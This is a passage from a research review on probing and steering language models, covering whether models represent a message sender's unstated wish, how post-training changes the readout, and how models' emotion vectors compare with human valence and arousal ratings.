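| Opening requests celebration or critique | 4 | 90 to 100 | 69 |
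| Context implies a wish for recognition or critique | 6 | 87 to 95 | 65 |
| Opening asks for a listener or for solutions | 2 | 97 to 100 | 79 |
| Context implies a wish for support or for help | 6 | 71 to 86 | 57 |

In the original messages, only the critique openings contain an instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting instructions. In the second row, both senders make a request, as in "please just celebrate this with me", and the probe still does well. The lexical baseline also rises, because people who ask for celebration use different words from people who ask for criticism.

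In the third row, neither sender states a wish. One says the object is "a birthday present for my mom", and the other says "it's going in my portfolio". Of all the tests, this one comes closest to Grice's distinction, and the probe beats the baseline by more than 20 percentage points in every model.

A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe might have detected warmth instead of intent. Kwon therefore wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. Accuracy was 83 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and 63 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 75 to 80 per cent. The 83 per cent for Qwen is good evidence that the probe does not depend on warmth alone, but the 63 per cent for Llama is not, because accuracy with shuffled labels had reached 61 per cent in the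 main experiment. Probes trained and tested on messages of the same tone had perfect accuracy, so Llama may well represent the intent in both tones, but along different directions.

The contrast between support and help is the best evidence that the finding extends beyond people sharing something they made. In these messages, the sender describes a difficulty, and the context implies that they want either someone to listen or a solution. Accuracy, measured on only 40 messages of each kind, is lower than for recognition and critique, but above the baseline in all six models. A small test on more natural writing also supports the finding. The probe trained on templates correctly classified all 23 messages that Kwon wrote freely, such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone".

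The six models, from four families, are Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon tested less fully, scored 99 per cent on stated wishes and 93 per cent on implied ones. Probes on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B also reached 99 per cent, so these models acquire the distinction while learning to predict text, before any training as assistants. One would expect this if the sender's wish helps to predict what comes next in a conversation.

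Each model has an intent direction, but these directions may differ between models. Kwon fitted a linear map from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B to those of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to Qwen's intent direction. The mapped direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with Llama's own. But the map predicted Llama's activations on new messages less accurately than a constant guess would have, and unlike a Procrustes map, it could stretch some directions more than others. Kwon treats the result as exploratory, and it provides little evidence about whether the model families share a representation.

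### When the reply ignores the wish

To measure the readout, the step from representation to reply, Kwon gave each model the 60 messages whose senders wanted recognition and counted how often it replied without offering feedback. Kwon used a word list to classify the replies automatically. Three people, including Kwon, also classified 60 of the replies without knowing how they had been produced, and the word list's results matched the majority judgment for 88 per cent of them.

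| Model | Layers | Layer steered | Wish respected, no steering (%) | Wish respected, steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 30 | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 16 | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19 | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 41 | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 22 | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32 | 22 | 93 | 96 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence intervals with and without steering do not overlap. The other three models already respected the wish most of the time, so steering had little room to improve them. Size does not explain the split, since Mistral-7B and the small Phi-3.5-mini do better than Qwen2.5-14B. Kwon preregistered a geometric explanation, predicting that models that respect the wish more often would have an intent direction closer to the direction that favours acknowledgement over feedback at the start of a reply. Mistral fitted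 the prediction, but the test was inconclusive because Phi, which respected the wish most often, had the two directions furthest apart of the six models.

Kwon's description of the intent as "discarded" in the three weaker models is too strong. Without steering, these models offered feedback on 35 to 43 per cent of the messages whose senders wanted recognition and on 68 to 80 per cent of those whose senders asked for critique. The sender's wish, or something correlated with it, therefore makes a large difference to the reply, though not as large as the probe's perfect score would allow. Offering feedback also isn't always a mistake, and Kwon grants that a kind reader might add a gentle note as well.

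Prompting works about as well as steering. When the prompt stated explicitly what the sender wanted, Qwen2.5-3B complied 93 per cent of the time. But a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for reduced compliance from 65 to 45 per cent, apparently because the model interpreted it as encouragement to help.

### Why the first steering vector failed

Kwon first tried to steer the model by adding a difference-of-means vector computed at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe was perfect, but this tended to increase unwanted feedback. Kwon's explanation is that the model is about to offer feedback on many of the recognition messages, so their average activation contains that tendency as well as the wish for recognition, and adding the vector strengthens both.

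This explanation is incomplete, because a difference of means subtracts the average for critique messages, which draw even more feedback, so the vector should point away from feedback. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes another way such a vector can fail. In individual attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, Torop and colleagues found differences of means that separate texts with a concept from texts without it very well but suppress the concept when added. The later heads that also detect the concept then respond as if it were absent. When Torop and colleagues used this response to decide which vectors to subtract instead of add, steering improved in 27 of 30 experiments. Kwon steered the residual stream rather than single heads, so the same thing may not have happened there, but subtracting the failed vector would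 be an easy test.

Steering succeeded after Kwon both replaced the difference of means with the weights of a trained probe and moved from layer 24 to layer 30. Unlike a difference of means, a probe gives little weight to differences that are large on average but unreliable. Kwon did not systematically compare the two kinds of vector at both layers, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. A search through the layers suggests that depth mattered. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layer 24 left the share of respected wishes at 67 per cent, near its starting point, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100 per cent.

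Words of acknowledgement also first become likely as the opening of the reply at layer 28. A vector added earlier can lose its effect as it passes through layers that have not yet begun to determine the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering begins to work much earlier, at about layer 14 of 32, and less abruptly. The best layer for steering is 57 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-7B and 85 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, so the best depth varies even within one model family. Switching off the late attention heads one at a time had almost no effect, which suggests that the model uses many components to turn the wish into a reply. Kwon had no concept that the model acts on reliably for comparison, so it may be that all concepts become readable some layers before steering with them works.

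Searching for the best layer can make the effect look larger than it is. To check for this in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon chose the layer and strength using some objects and measured the effect on others, and the improvement remained. Kwon did not run this check on the other four models.

The evidence that the direction is specific to the sender's wish is weaker. Kwon steered the replies to 24 messages both towards and away from critique, and counted how many more contained feedback when steered towards it. The learned direction produced a difference of 14 messages in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of 48 random vectors of the same length produced differences of 13 and 15, though most did far worse.

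Steering towards recognition also reduced feedback for people who had asked for it. The share of critique messages that received feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent and from 80 to 12 per cent in the two smaller Qwen models, but only from 68 to 42 per cent in Llama. In the Qwen models, the vector therefore works much like a general switch for feedback. Kwon argues against this reading because the vector is nearly perpendicular to a direction fitted to the feedback in the replies, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.13. But noise can make two directions nearly perpendicular when they are estimated from so few examples in thousands of dimensions, and the change in behaviour is more direct evidence.

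The effect also fades over the course of longer replies in Qwen2.5-3B, which begin with praise and drift back to advice. For the contrast between support and help, random vectors changed the replies as much as the learned one, so there is no evidence that the models use that direction. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen respected wishes for recognition 78 per cent of the time without steering, so the gap may be narrower or absent in the much larger models now in use. The evidence that models represent the sender's wish is much broader than the evidence that this direction controls how they respond to it.

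### How post-training changes the readout

A gap between what a model represents and what it answers also occurs in judgments that don't concern a speaker's intent. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers on whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, whether a negated statement is true, and whether a hotel review is genuine. Unlike Kwon, Laubrock compared answers before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The six model families were Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss open model.

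Laubrock scored answers by the probability the model gave to each of the two possible words, and converted this to a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

Here AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text receives a stronger "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the scores order the two texts no better than chance, and a d′ of 1 means they order them correctly about three times in four. A negative d′ means the human text receives the stronger "AI" score more often than the AI text does. A general reluctance to answer "AI" cannot make d′ negative, because it would shift all the scores equally.

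For statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the highest possible d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
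| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training corrected the answers of four models, while their probe scores stayed at or near the maximum. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less certain because these models rarely answered with either expected word.

Post-training generally made models worse at judging authorship. It lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average, and left several models below zero. Probes distinguished the same texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for 25-word chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple word counts did as well or better, so the models mostly failed to use differences in vocabulary and style. The result for hotel reviews was less clear. Probes separated genuine from fake reviews well, but the models' answers stayed poor, and post-training changed them by small amounts in different directions.

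Such comparisons favour the probe, because it is trained on labelled examples while the model receives only a question. Laubrock reduced this advantage by putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt. The answers about chat messages improved in 8 of 11 conditions, but the post-trained models remained worse than their base models wherever Laubrock could compare them.

Post-training mostly left the representation alone and changed the readout. Probes trained on a base model's activations at the text itself worked almost as well in its post-trained version. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes became less accurate in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. Laubrock also copied activations between versions of the same model. From about the middle of the network onwards, the change was at the positions after the text, where the prompt asks for an answer. Earlier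 in the network, the change could also be at the text itself. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activations at the negated statement transferred 82 per cent of the repair, so fine-tuning had changed how this model represents a negated statement as well as how it answers.

Whether post-training helps seems to depend on the examples in its data. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. The labelled articles raised d′ on other newspaper texts from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in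 chats.

By analogy, the habit of offering feedback to people who only want recognition could come from training an assistant on conversations in which people mostly want advice. Kwon's probes are consistent with this, since they show that the base models already represent the difference between the two intents. But without a measurement of how often the base models offer feedback, nobody can tell whether post-training creates the habit. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) documents a similar gap between what models represent and what they use, in this case for the unstated conditions that a task depends on. It finds the gap in 14 models, with causal evidence from two.

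### Tests that look only at replies

Researchers can also test the understanding of intent without opening the model. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, say that a model understands intent if it gives the same distribution of replies to differently worded prompts with one purpose, and different distributions to prompts with different purposes. They assign each reply a value v, scale the values so that their total variance is 1, and divide the variance into three parts:

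$$1 = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p] \mid I)\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{remaining variation}}$$

where I is the intent and p the prompt. A model that responds to what people want should have a large first term and a small second one. To vary the wording, Kunievsky and Evans translated each prompt through a series of languages and back into English. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually had a larger share for intent, but the gains were often modest and differed between topics such as health and travel.

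This design reverses Kwon's, which keeps the final words and changes the purpose. Translation preserves the literal content of a prompt, so it tests whether a model ignores incidental wording but not whether it recognizes an implied meaning. The definition of intent requires much less than Grice's. Asking whether a fair coin will land heads and asking whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive count as the same intent here, because both call for an even split between two answers. A poor score may also reflect a failure of the readout alone.

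*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Lee, 2025) uses a test closer to the birdhouse messages. The same Korean sentence appears in two contexts, and the speaker means it literally in one and indirectly in the other. Most models did significantly worse on the indirect meaning, although the best, Claude 3 Opus, did not. These models are now old, and *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that larger models' interpretations of what a remark implies are closer to people's.

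Recent models still have difficulty with indirect requests. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, in two systems that search and act on email. Indirect phrasing lowered performance in all six combinations, significantly in five. Part of the drop may have nothing to do with understanding the request's purpose, because indirect requests often omit the verb that names the action, which gives the system less to search for.

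### Irony, indirect requests and intentional harm

Few studies have probed models on these subjects, and the evidence on irony and indirect requests is almost entirely behavioural. *(RSA)^2* (2025) pairs 50 scenarios in which a speaker is ironic with 50 altered versions in which the speaker means the words literally. A probe could use these pairs in much the same way as Kwon's. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) examines the inside of models and steers their writing towards more metaphorical or more literal language, but a metaphor is a way of expressing something rather than a purpose.

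The closest study to this kind of experiment looks at rhetorical questions, which people ask to make a point rather than to learn something. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on human-labelled questions, nearly 5,000 from Twitter and about 970 from Reddit. The models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, are larger than most in this field. The probes scored 0.8 to 0.9 on questions from the same source as their training data and 0.7 to 0.8 on questions from the other source, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

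Despite that result, the two collections did not yield one shared representation of rhetorical intent. Their directions had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues used each direction to rank the same questions from most to least rhetorical. Of the questions that appeared in either top fifth, often less than 20 per cent appeared in both. The Reddit direction gave higher scores to questions that structure a long argument, and the Twitter direction to short interjections. One of the Twitter direction's highest scores went to a genuine request for information. The probe in the birdhouse experiment may also depend on cues that other people's messages would lack, even though it transferred to 23 new messages.

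Moral judgments depend heavily on whether someone caused harm on purpose, and here too most of the available evidence concerns models' answers. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) asked people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 whether an agent had intended a harm. Both models' judgments correlated with those of people, who saw more intention when the harm was a means to the agent's goal than when it was a side effect. These experiments cannot show whether a model represents the agent's intention or relies on how harmful the outcome sounds. A version of Kwon's design could separate the two by placing the same description of an injury after either a clause about a plan or a clause about an accident.

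## Emotion vectors compared with human ratings

Researchers can compare models with human ratings for emotions, but not for intentions. For about half a century, psychologists have asked people to rate the valence and arousal of emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with such ratings in April 2026, and other researchers soon made similar comparisons in open-weight models. These researchers agree that the main axis of a model's emotion vectors tends to match valence. Their results for arousal conflict, largely because they measured it differently.

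### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their 171 emotion vectors from 205,200 stories written by Claude, on topics such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or an athlete whose coach wants to switch his position. They told Claude to convey each emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. In one calm story, a basketball player hears about his new position, spins the ball on his finger and says "Let's see how it goes." In one desperate story, a man whose rent cheque has bounced walks into a pawn shop chewing the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to confirm that they conveyed the intended emotion.

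They usually read the activations at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. After averaging each story from the 50th token onward, the recipe comes down to two subtractions:

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \bar h, \qquad \tilde v_e = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

Here h̄ₑ is the average activation over the stories for emotion e, and h̄ is the average over all 171 emotions. Subtracting h̄ removes what the stories share, such as narrative style. Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so a topic that is sad in itself contributes equally to all the averages, and subtracting h̄ largely removes its effect too.

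The vectors p are the K directions that account for half the variation in neutral text. Claude wrote this text as matter-of-fact dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, in which even pleasantries were not allowed. Removing these directions reduced token-to-token noise, but the main findings held without this step.

### Evidence that the vectors follow meaning

Stories written without the word "grief" still contain other words associated with grief. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well such vocabulary identifies a story's emotion, using static word embeddings. These assign each word one fixed vector, computed from the words it tends to appear near. Each story is represented by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 that a small Qwen model had written under the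 same instructions for 12 emotions. Directions built from the averaged word vectors ranked a story with the right emotion above a story with another emotion 84 to 88 per cent of the time. A classifier can therefore recognise these emotions quite well without a language model processing the text.

Better evidence comes from texts that differ by a word or a digit. In one template, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activations just before the model's reply and found that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger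 one. An average of word vectors could reflect the different number, but it could not combine that number with the drug to determine that the dose is dangerous.

Two further checks gave similar results. In the first, a user wrote of either feeling or "not feeling" an emotion. At the emotion word, the vector for that emotion was equally active in both cases in early layers, but in late layers its activity fell to nearly zero when the user wrote of "not feeling" it. In the second, a user said that a ten-year marriage had been going either badly or well, then described an anniversary party in the same words each time, which isolates the effect of the earlier context, as Kwon's birdhouse messages do. In late layers, activity during the shared sentence differed between the two versions, and just before the reply the "happy" vector was considerably more active when the marriage was going well.

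Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated this part of the study with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that its emotion vectors also respond to emotions that a prompt doesn't name and to changes in quantities. Both studies compared the vectors with the emotions the researchers expected each prompt to evoke, not with ratings from a group of people. The checks therefore show that the vectors respond to more than vocabulary, but they don't measure how closely the vectors match human judgment.

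### The axes of the emotion space

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors. The first accounts for 26 per cent of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15 per cent and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 words that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, positions on the first component correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that the model's positions and the human ratings share about two thirds of their variation for valence and somewhat under half for arousal.

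Sorting the vectors into ten groups by similarity also produced recognisable families, such as joy with excitement and anger with hostility. The arrangement stayed much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones. None of this surprised Sofroniew and colleagues, who thought simple word embeddings might show similar structure. They treated the geometry as a sanity check on the vectors, and mainly studied how adding the vectors changes the model's behaviour.

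### The same recipe in a base model

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied the recipe to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories to the same specification. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. Hollowell took the activations from layer 31 of 46, matching the depth Sofroniew and colleagues used, and also built a second set of vectors from Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

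| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | Gemma 2 27B, input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation on first component (%) | 26 | 26.7 | 23.1 |
| Variation on second component (%) | 15 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| First component and human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second component and human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The correlations at layer 31 are imprecise because they are based on only 45 words. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both of Claude's figures fall inside these ranges, so there is no evidence that either model matches human ratings more closely. The valence and arousal axes are also distinct, since each barely correlates with human ratings of the other dimension.

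Gemma was never trained as an assistant, so a model can acquire this geometry just by learning to predict text. But Gemma and Claude differ in developer, design and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Claude also wrote the stories that both models processed, so part of their agreement may come from how Claude writes about emotions.

Part of the result comes from vocabulary, since the input embeddings already match valence ratings moderately. The embeddings' table of similarities between emotions also resembles the one at layer 31, with a score of 0.88 where 1 would be identical. Arousal is nearly absent from the embeddings, so it seems to depend on how the model combines words in context.

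Even so, Hollowell did not count the arousal result as a replication. Hollowell required an axis to hold up across layers and across emotion sets of different sizes, and only valence did. The correlation with valence was about 0.5 in the early layers and 0.73 in the later ones. The correlation between the second component and arousal switched between positive and negative up to layer 26, then stayed positive and peaked at 0.74 at layer 38.

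Hollowell also checked whether the geometry appears in text that Claude did not write. In 723 documents from public collections, vectors with similar directions tended to be active at the same tokens, and the two measures of similarity correlated at 0.91. These documents were the ones that activated the vectors most strongly, so the figure may not hold for ordinary text. Single tokens were a poor guide to what a vector represents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the most active token in the collection was a numeral, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word such as "the". The passages around these tokens were usually emotional, so the vectors are more useful for finding an emotional passage than for locating the emotion within it.

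### Smaller models and other authors

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of which model wrote the stories. They used two small instruction-tuned models, the Swiss Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both collections. The human ratings came from the NRC lexicon, which is newer and much larger than the 1977 list. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer between the first component and valence, and between the second component and arousal.

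| Model reading the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.20 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.43 (layer 36) |

The valence figures are close to Claude's whatever the source of the stories. The arousal figures roughly double when either model reads Gemma's stories, so the increase must come from the stories rather than from a special fit between a model and its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma varied the intensity of its stories more, but they have not analysed the texts. With about 170 words, a correlation at a single layer typically differs from zero by about 0.08 through chance, so a figure of 0.2 is weak evidence when it is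 the highest across 31 or 40 layers.

The first component's correlation with valence peaks at very different layers in the two models. Van der Ben and colleagues describe valence as emerging late in Apertus-8B and fading early in Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus-8B, the component correlates only weakly with valence from layer 2 to about layer 18, after which the correlation climbs quickly to 0.7 or more. In Gemma-4-E4B reading its own stories, the correlation drops from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and does not recover.

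This drop may reflect a change in what the first component captures more than a loss of information about valence. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changes across Gemma's drop, so van der Ben and colleagues concluded that the model still holds the information. When Apertus reads Gemma's stories, the correlation similarly falls from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.09 at layer 2, then stays almost constant for over ten layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so information about valence is unlikely to disappear in one step. At these depths, the first component probably captures some larger difference between the stories, such as length or style. A probe trained to predict valence at each layer would settle the question, because it could find the information along any direction.

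### Why the results for arousal differ

The clearest conflict is with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It used Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions, and subtracted the average activation on neutral comments from the average for each emotion. In Llama, the first component correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings of the 27 emotion words, but no single component correlated above 0.54 with its arousal ratings.

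Sun and colleagues could recover arousal only by fitting a weighted combination of components to the models' own ratings. This raised the correlation to 0.87 in Llama and to about 0.8 in the Qwen models. When they fitted human ratings instead, the correlations were higher, between 0.83 and 0.95.

Hollowell traced the conflict to the number of emotions. The median correlation between the second principal component of the Gemma vectors and arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when Hollowell recomputed the components for random sets of 27 emotions. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.65, which includes the 0.54 that Sun and colleagues found. Removing the clean-up step or changing the source of the ratings had much less effect. When Hollowell fitted several components to the arousal ratings, as Sun and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.89, close to theirs.

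The reason is that principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. In Gemma, the second and third components account for similar shares of the variance, 13.4 and 11.6 per cent. When shares are this close, leaving out a few emotions can swap the two directions or rotate both. If the second component ends up halfway between arousal and an unrelated contrast, its correlation with arousal falls by about 30 per cent, even though the vectors contain as much information about arousal as before. Hollowell's results across layers fit this explanation. At layer 26, the second component alone correlated with arousal at 0.41, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71.

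The size of the emotion set is probably not the only cause, though. Sun and colleagues also used different texts and read the activations at the last token instead of averaging them. Van der Ben and colleagues used all 171 emotions and still found almost no arousal axis with the Apertus stories. A large set of emotions makes an arousal axis easier to find, but it cannot make up for noisy vectors or stories that vary little in intensity. Vectors built from nine stories per emotion are far noisier than vectors built from 1,200.

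The high correlations from fitted combinations also overstate the agreement somewhat, because an ordinary regression on ten components would reach a correlation of about 0.6 even with 27 random ratings. A better test uses words that were not part of the fit. Sun and colleagues fitted axes in Llama to 27 emotions, then tested those axes on 44,728 English words with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They point out that arousal depends on the situation, which is missing when a word appears on its own. That would also explain why Hollowell found so little of it in the input embeddings.

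The studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In all of them, valence is easier to find than arousal. The vectors usually contain information about arousal too, but whether it appears as the second component depends on the choice of emotions, stories and layer.

### What the human ratings can and cannot test

Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings came from 300 people, who judged 151 English terms. Hollowell checked the arousal result in Gemma against two newer lists, which cover more words. The correlation was 0.64 with the NRC lexicon, which includes 161 of the 171 emotions, and 0.50 with ratings that Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published in 2013. The axis therefore does not depend on the 1977 list, but the choice of list affects the result more than the choice between Claude and Gemma does. All these comparisons use English words and stories, so the results may not hold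 for languages that divide up emotions differently.

Even a perfect match with human ratings of valence and arousal would leave much of the geometry untested, because the first two components account for only about 40 per cent of the variation between emotion vectors in both Claude and Gemma. Terror and fury are both unpleasant and intense, so these two axes hardly separate them, although their vectors fall into different families in the models. Russell and Mehrabian's ratings include a third dimension, dominance, which is low for terror and high for fury. Neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Hollowell tested dominance.

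Psychologists disagree about whether two dimensions are enough to describe emotion. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner found in 2017 that people's reports of their own feelings fell into 27 categories, with gradual transitions between them. Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that people build each instance of an emotion from bodily sensation, context and learned categories. If they are right, a single fixed position for "fear" oversimplifies fear in people, and so does a model that reproduces it.

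Psychologists also disagree about the shape of the two-dimensional map. Russell arranged the emotions in a circle, but later psychologists have often preferred a V, with neutral states at the bottom and both pleasant and unpleasant emotions becoming more activated as they grow stronger. Sun and colleagues report a circle in all three of their models. They divided the emotions' average distance from the centre by the spread of those distances and got 4.1 for Llama, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. But points scattered evenly over a disc would also score 2.8, so only the Llama result clearly suggests a ring.

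### From words to situations

Matching people's ratings of emotion words is a much easier test than matching their judgments about situations. A model can place "grief" near "sadness" just by learning that people use the two words in similar contexts. The vectors also average over many stories, up to 1,200 per emotion, so the average could be accurate even if the model misread many of them. Because a model wrote the stories to fit each label, few of them are likely to be cases that people would disagree about. In other situations, a cancelled party can disappoint one person and relieve another, and a reader has to work out which from the details.

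Choi and Weber (2026) ran the closest test against human judgments of whole texts in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They took 58,009 Reddit comments from the collection that Sun and colleagues used, each labelled for emotion by three or five people, and kept those with a single label that several raters agreed on. They then asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to choose an emotion for each comment. The models matched the human label for only 19, 14 and 21 per cent of comments respectively, though guessing among the 28 options would match only about 4 per cent.

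For each pair of emotions, Choi and Weber then trained a classifier on a model's activations for comments it had labelled correctly. They treated the classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions, since similar emotions are harder to tell apart, and drew a two-dimensional map from these distances. They then used a Procrustes transformation to align the map with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80, and the emotions formed a V in all three models.

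Using only the correctly labelled comments makes this test easier, because it leaves out the texts on which the model and people disagree. The valence and arousal ratings are also for emotion words, not for the comments themselves. When a model mislabelled a comment, its activations tended to lie between the emotion people had chosen and the model's answer, slightly closer to the human choice in early layers and to the model's answer in late ones. This suggests that the models represent part of what people see in a comment even when their answers differ, much as they represent a sender's wish without always following it.

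A stricter test would take passages that many people have rated for valence and arousal, and compare each passage's ratings with its position on the model's axes. Researchers would have to specify whose emotion they mean, because in the Tylenol example the user feels great while the "terrified" vector reflects the danger. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts to separate the user's feelings from the emotion of a suitable reply. Across these prompts, the emotion vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activity just before the model's answer. EmoBank, a collection of English sentences that people rated for valence and arousal, could supply the ratings for the stricter test. Sun and colleagues used a scoring program trained on EmoBank to grade what their models wrote, but they did not compare the ratings with the models' activations.

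## Moral directions compared with human-labelled text and moral psychology

Researchers compare models' emotion representations with people's ratings of single words, but for morality they mostly use texts that people have sorted into moral categories, and test whether a model's activations separate the texts in the same way. They also compare the layout of a model's moral directions with the layout predicted by Moral Foundations Theory. The agreement with people is weak where researchers have measured it, and the layout mostly differs from the theory's prediction, although both Yu et al. and Reblitz-Richardson conclude that models represent morality in a structured way.

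### From short scenarios to Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenarios that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. They had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style until they had over 200 for each of five moral foundations and for a control category, breaches of social norms. In one new care scenario, a teenager laughs loudly as someone fumbles with their groceries. In a check with 39 people, the new scenarios averaged 3.31 for wrongness on a five-point scale, close to the originals' 3.45.

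The direction for each foundation and layer is the average activation at the last token of the foundation's scenarios minus the average for the social-norm scenarios. The paper then tests these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. A post's score is the length of its activation along the foundation's direction. If the "care" direction captures what people mean by "care", posts labelled "care" should score higher on it than the baseline posts, which the paper calls non-moral in some places and social-norm posts in others.

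They ran the test on base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To compare models whose activations differ in size, they used a standardized distance:

$$\tilde W_1 = \frac{W_1(A, B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

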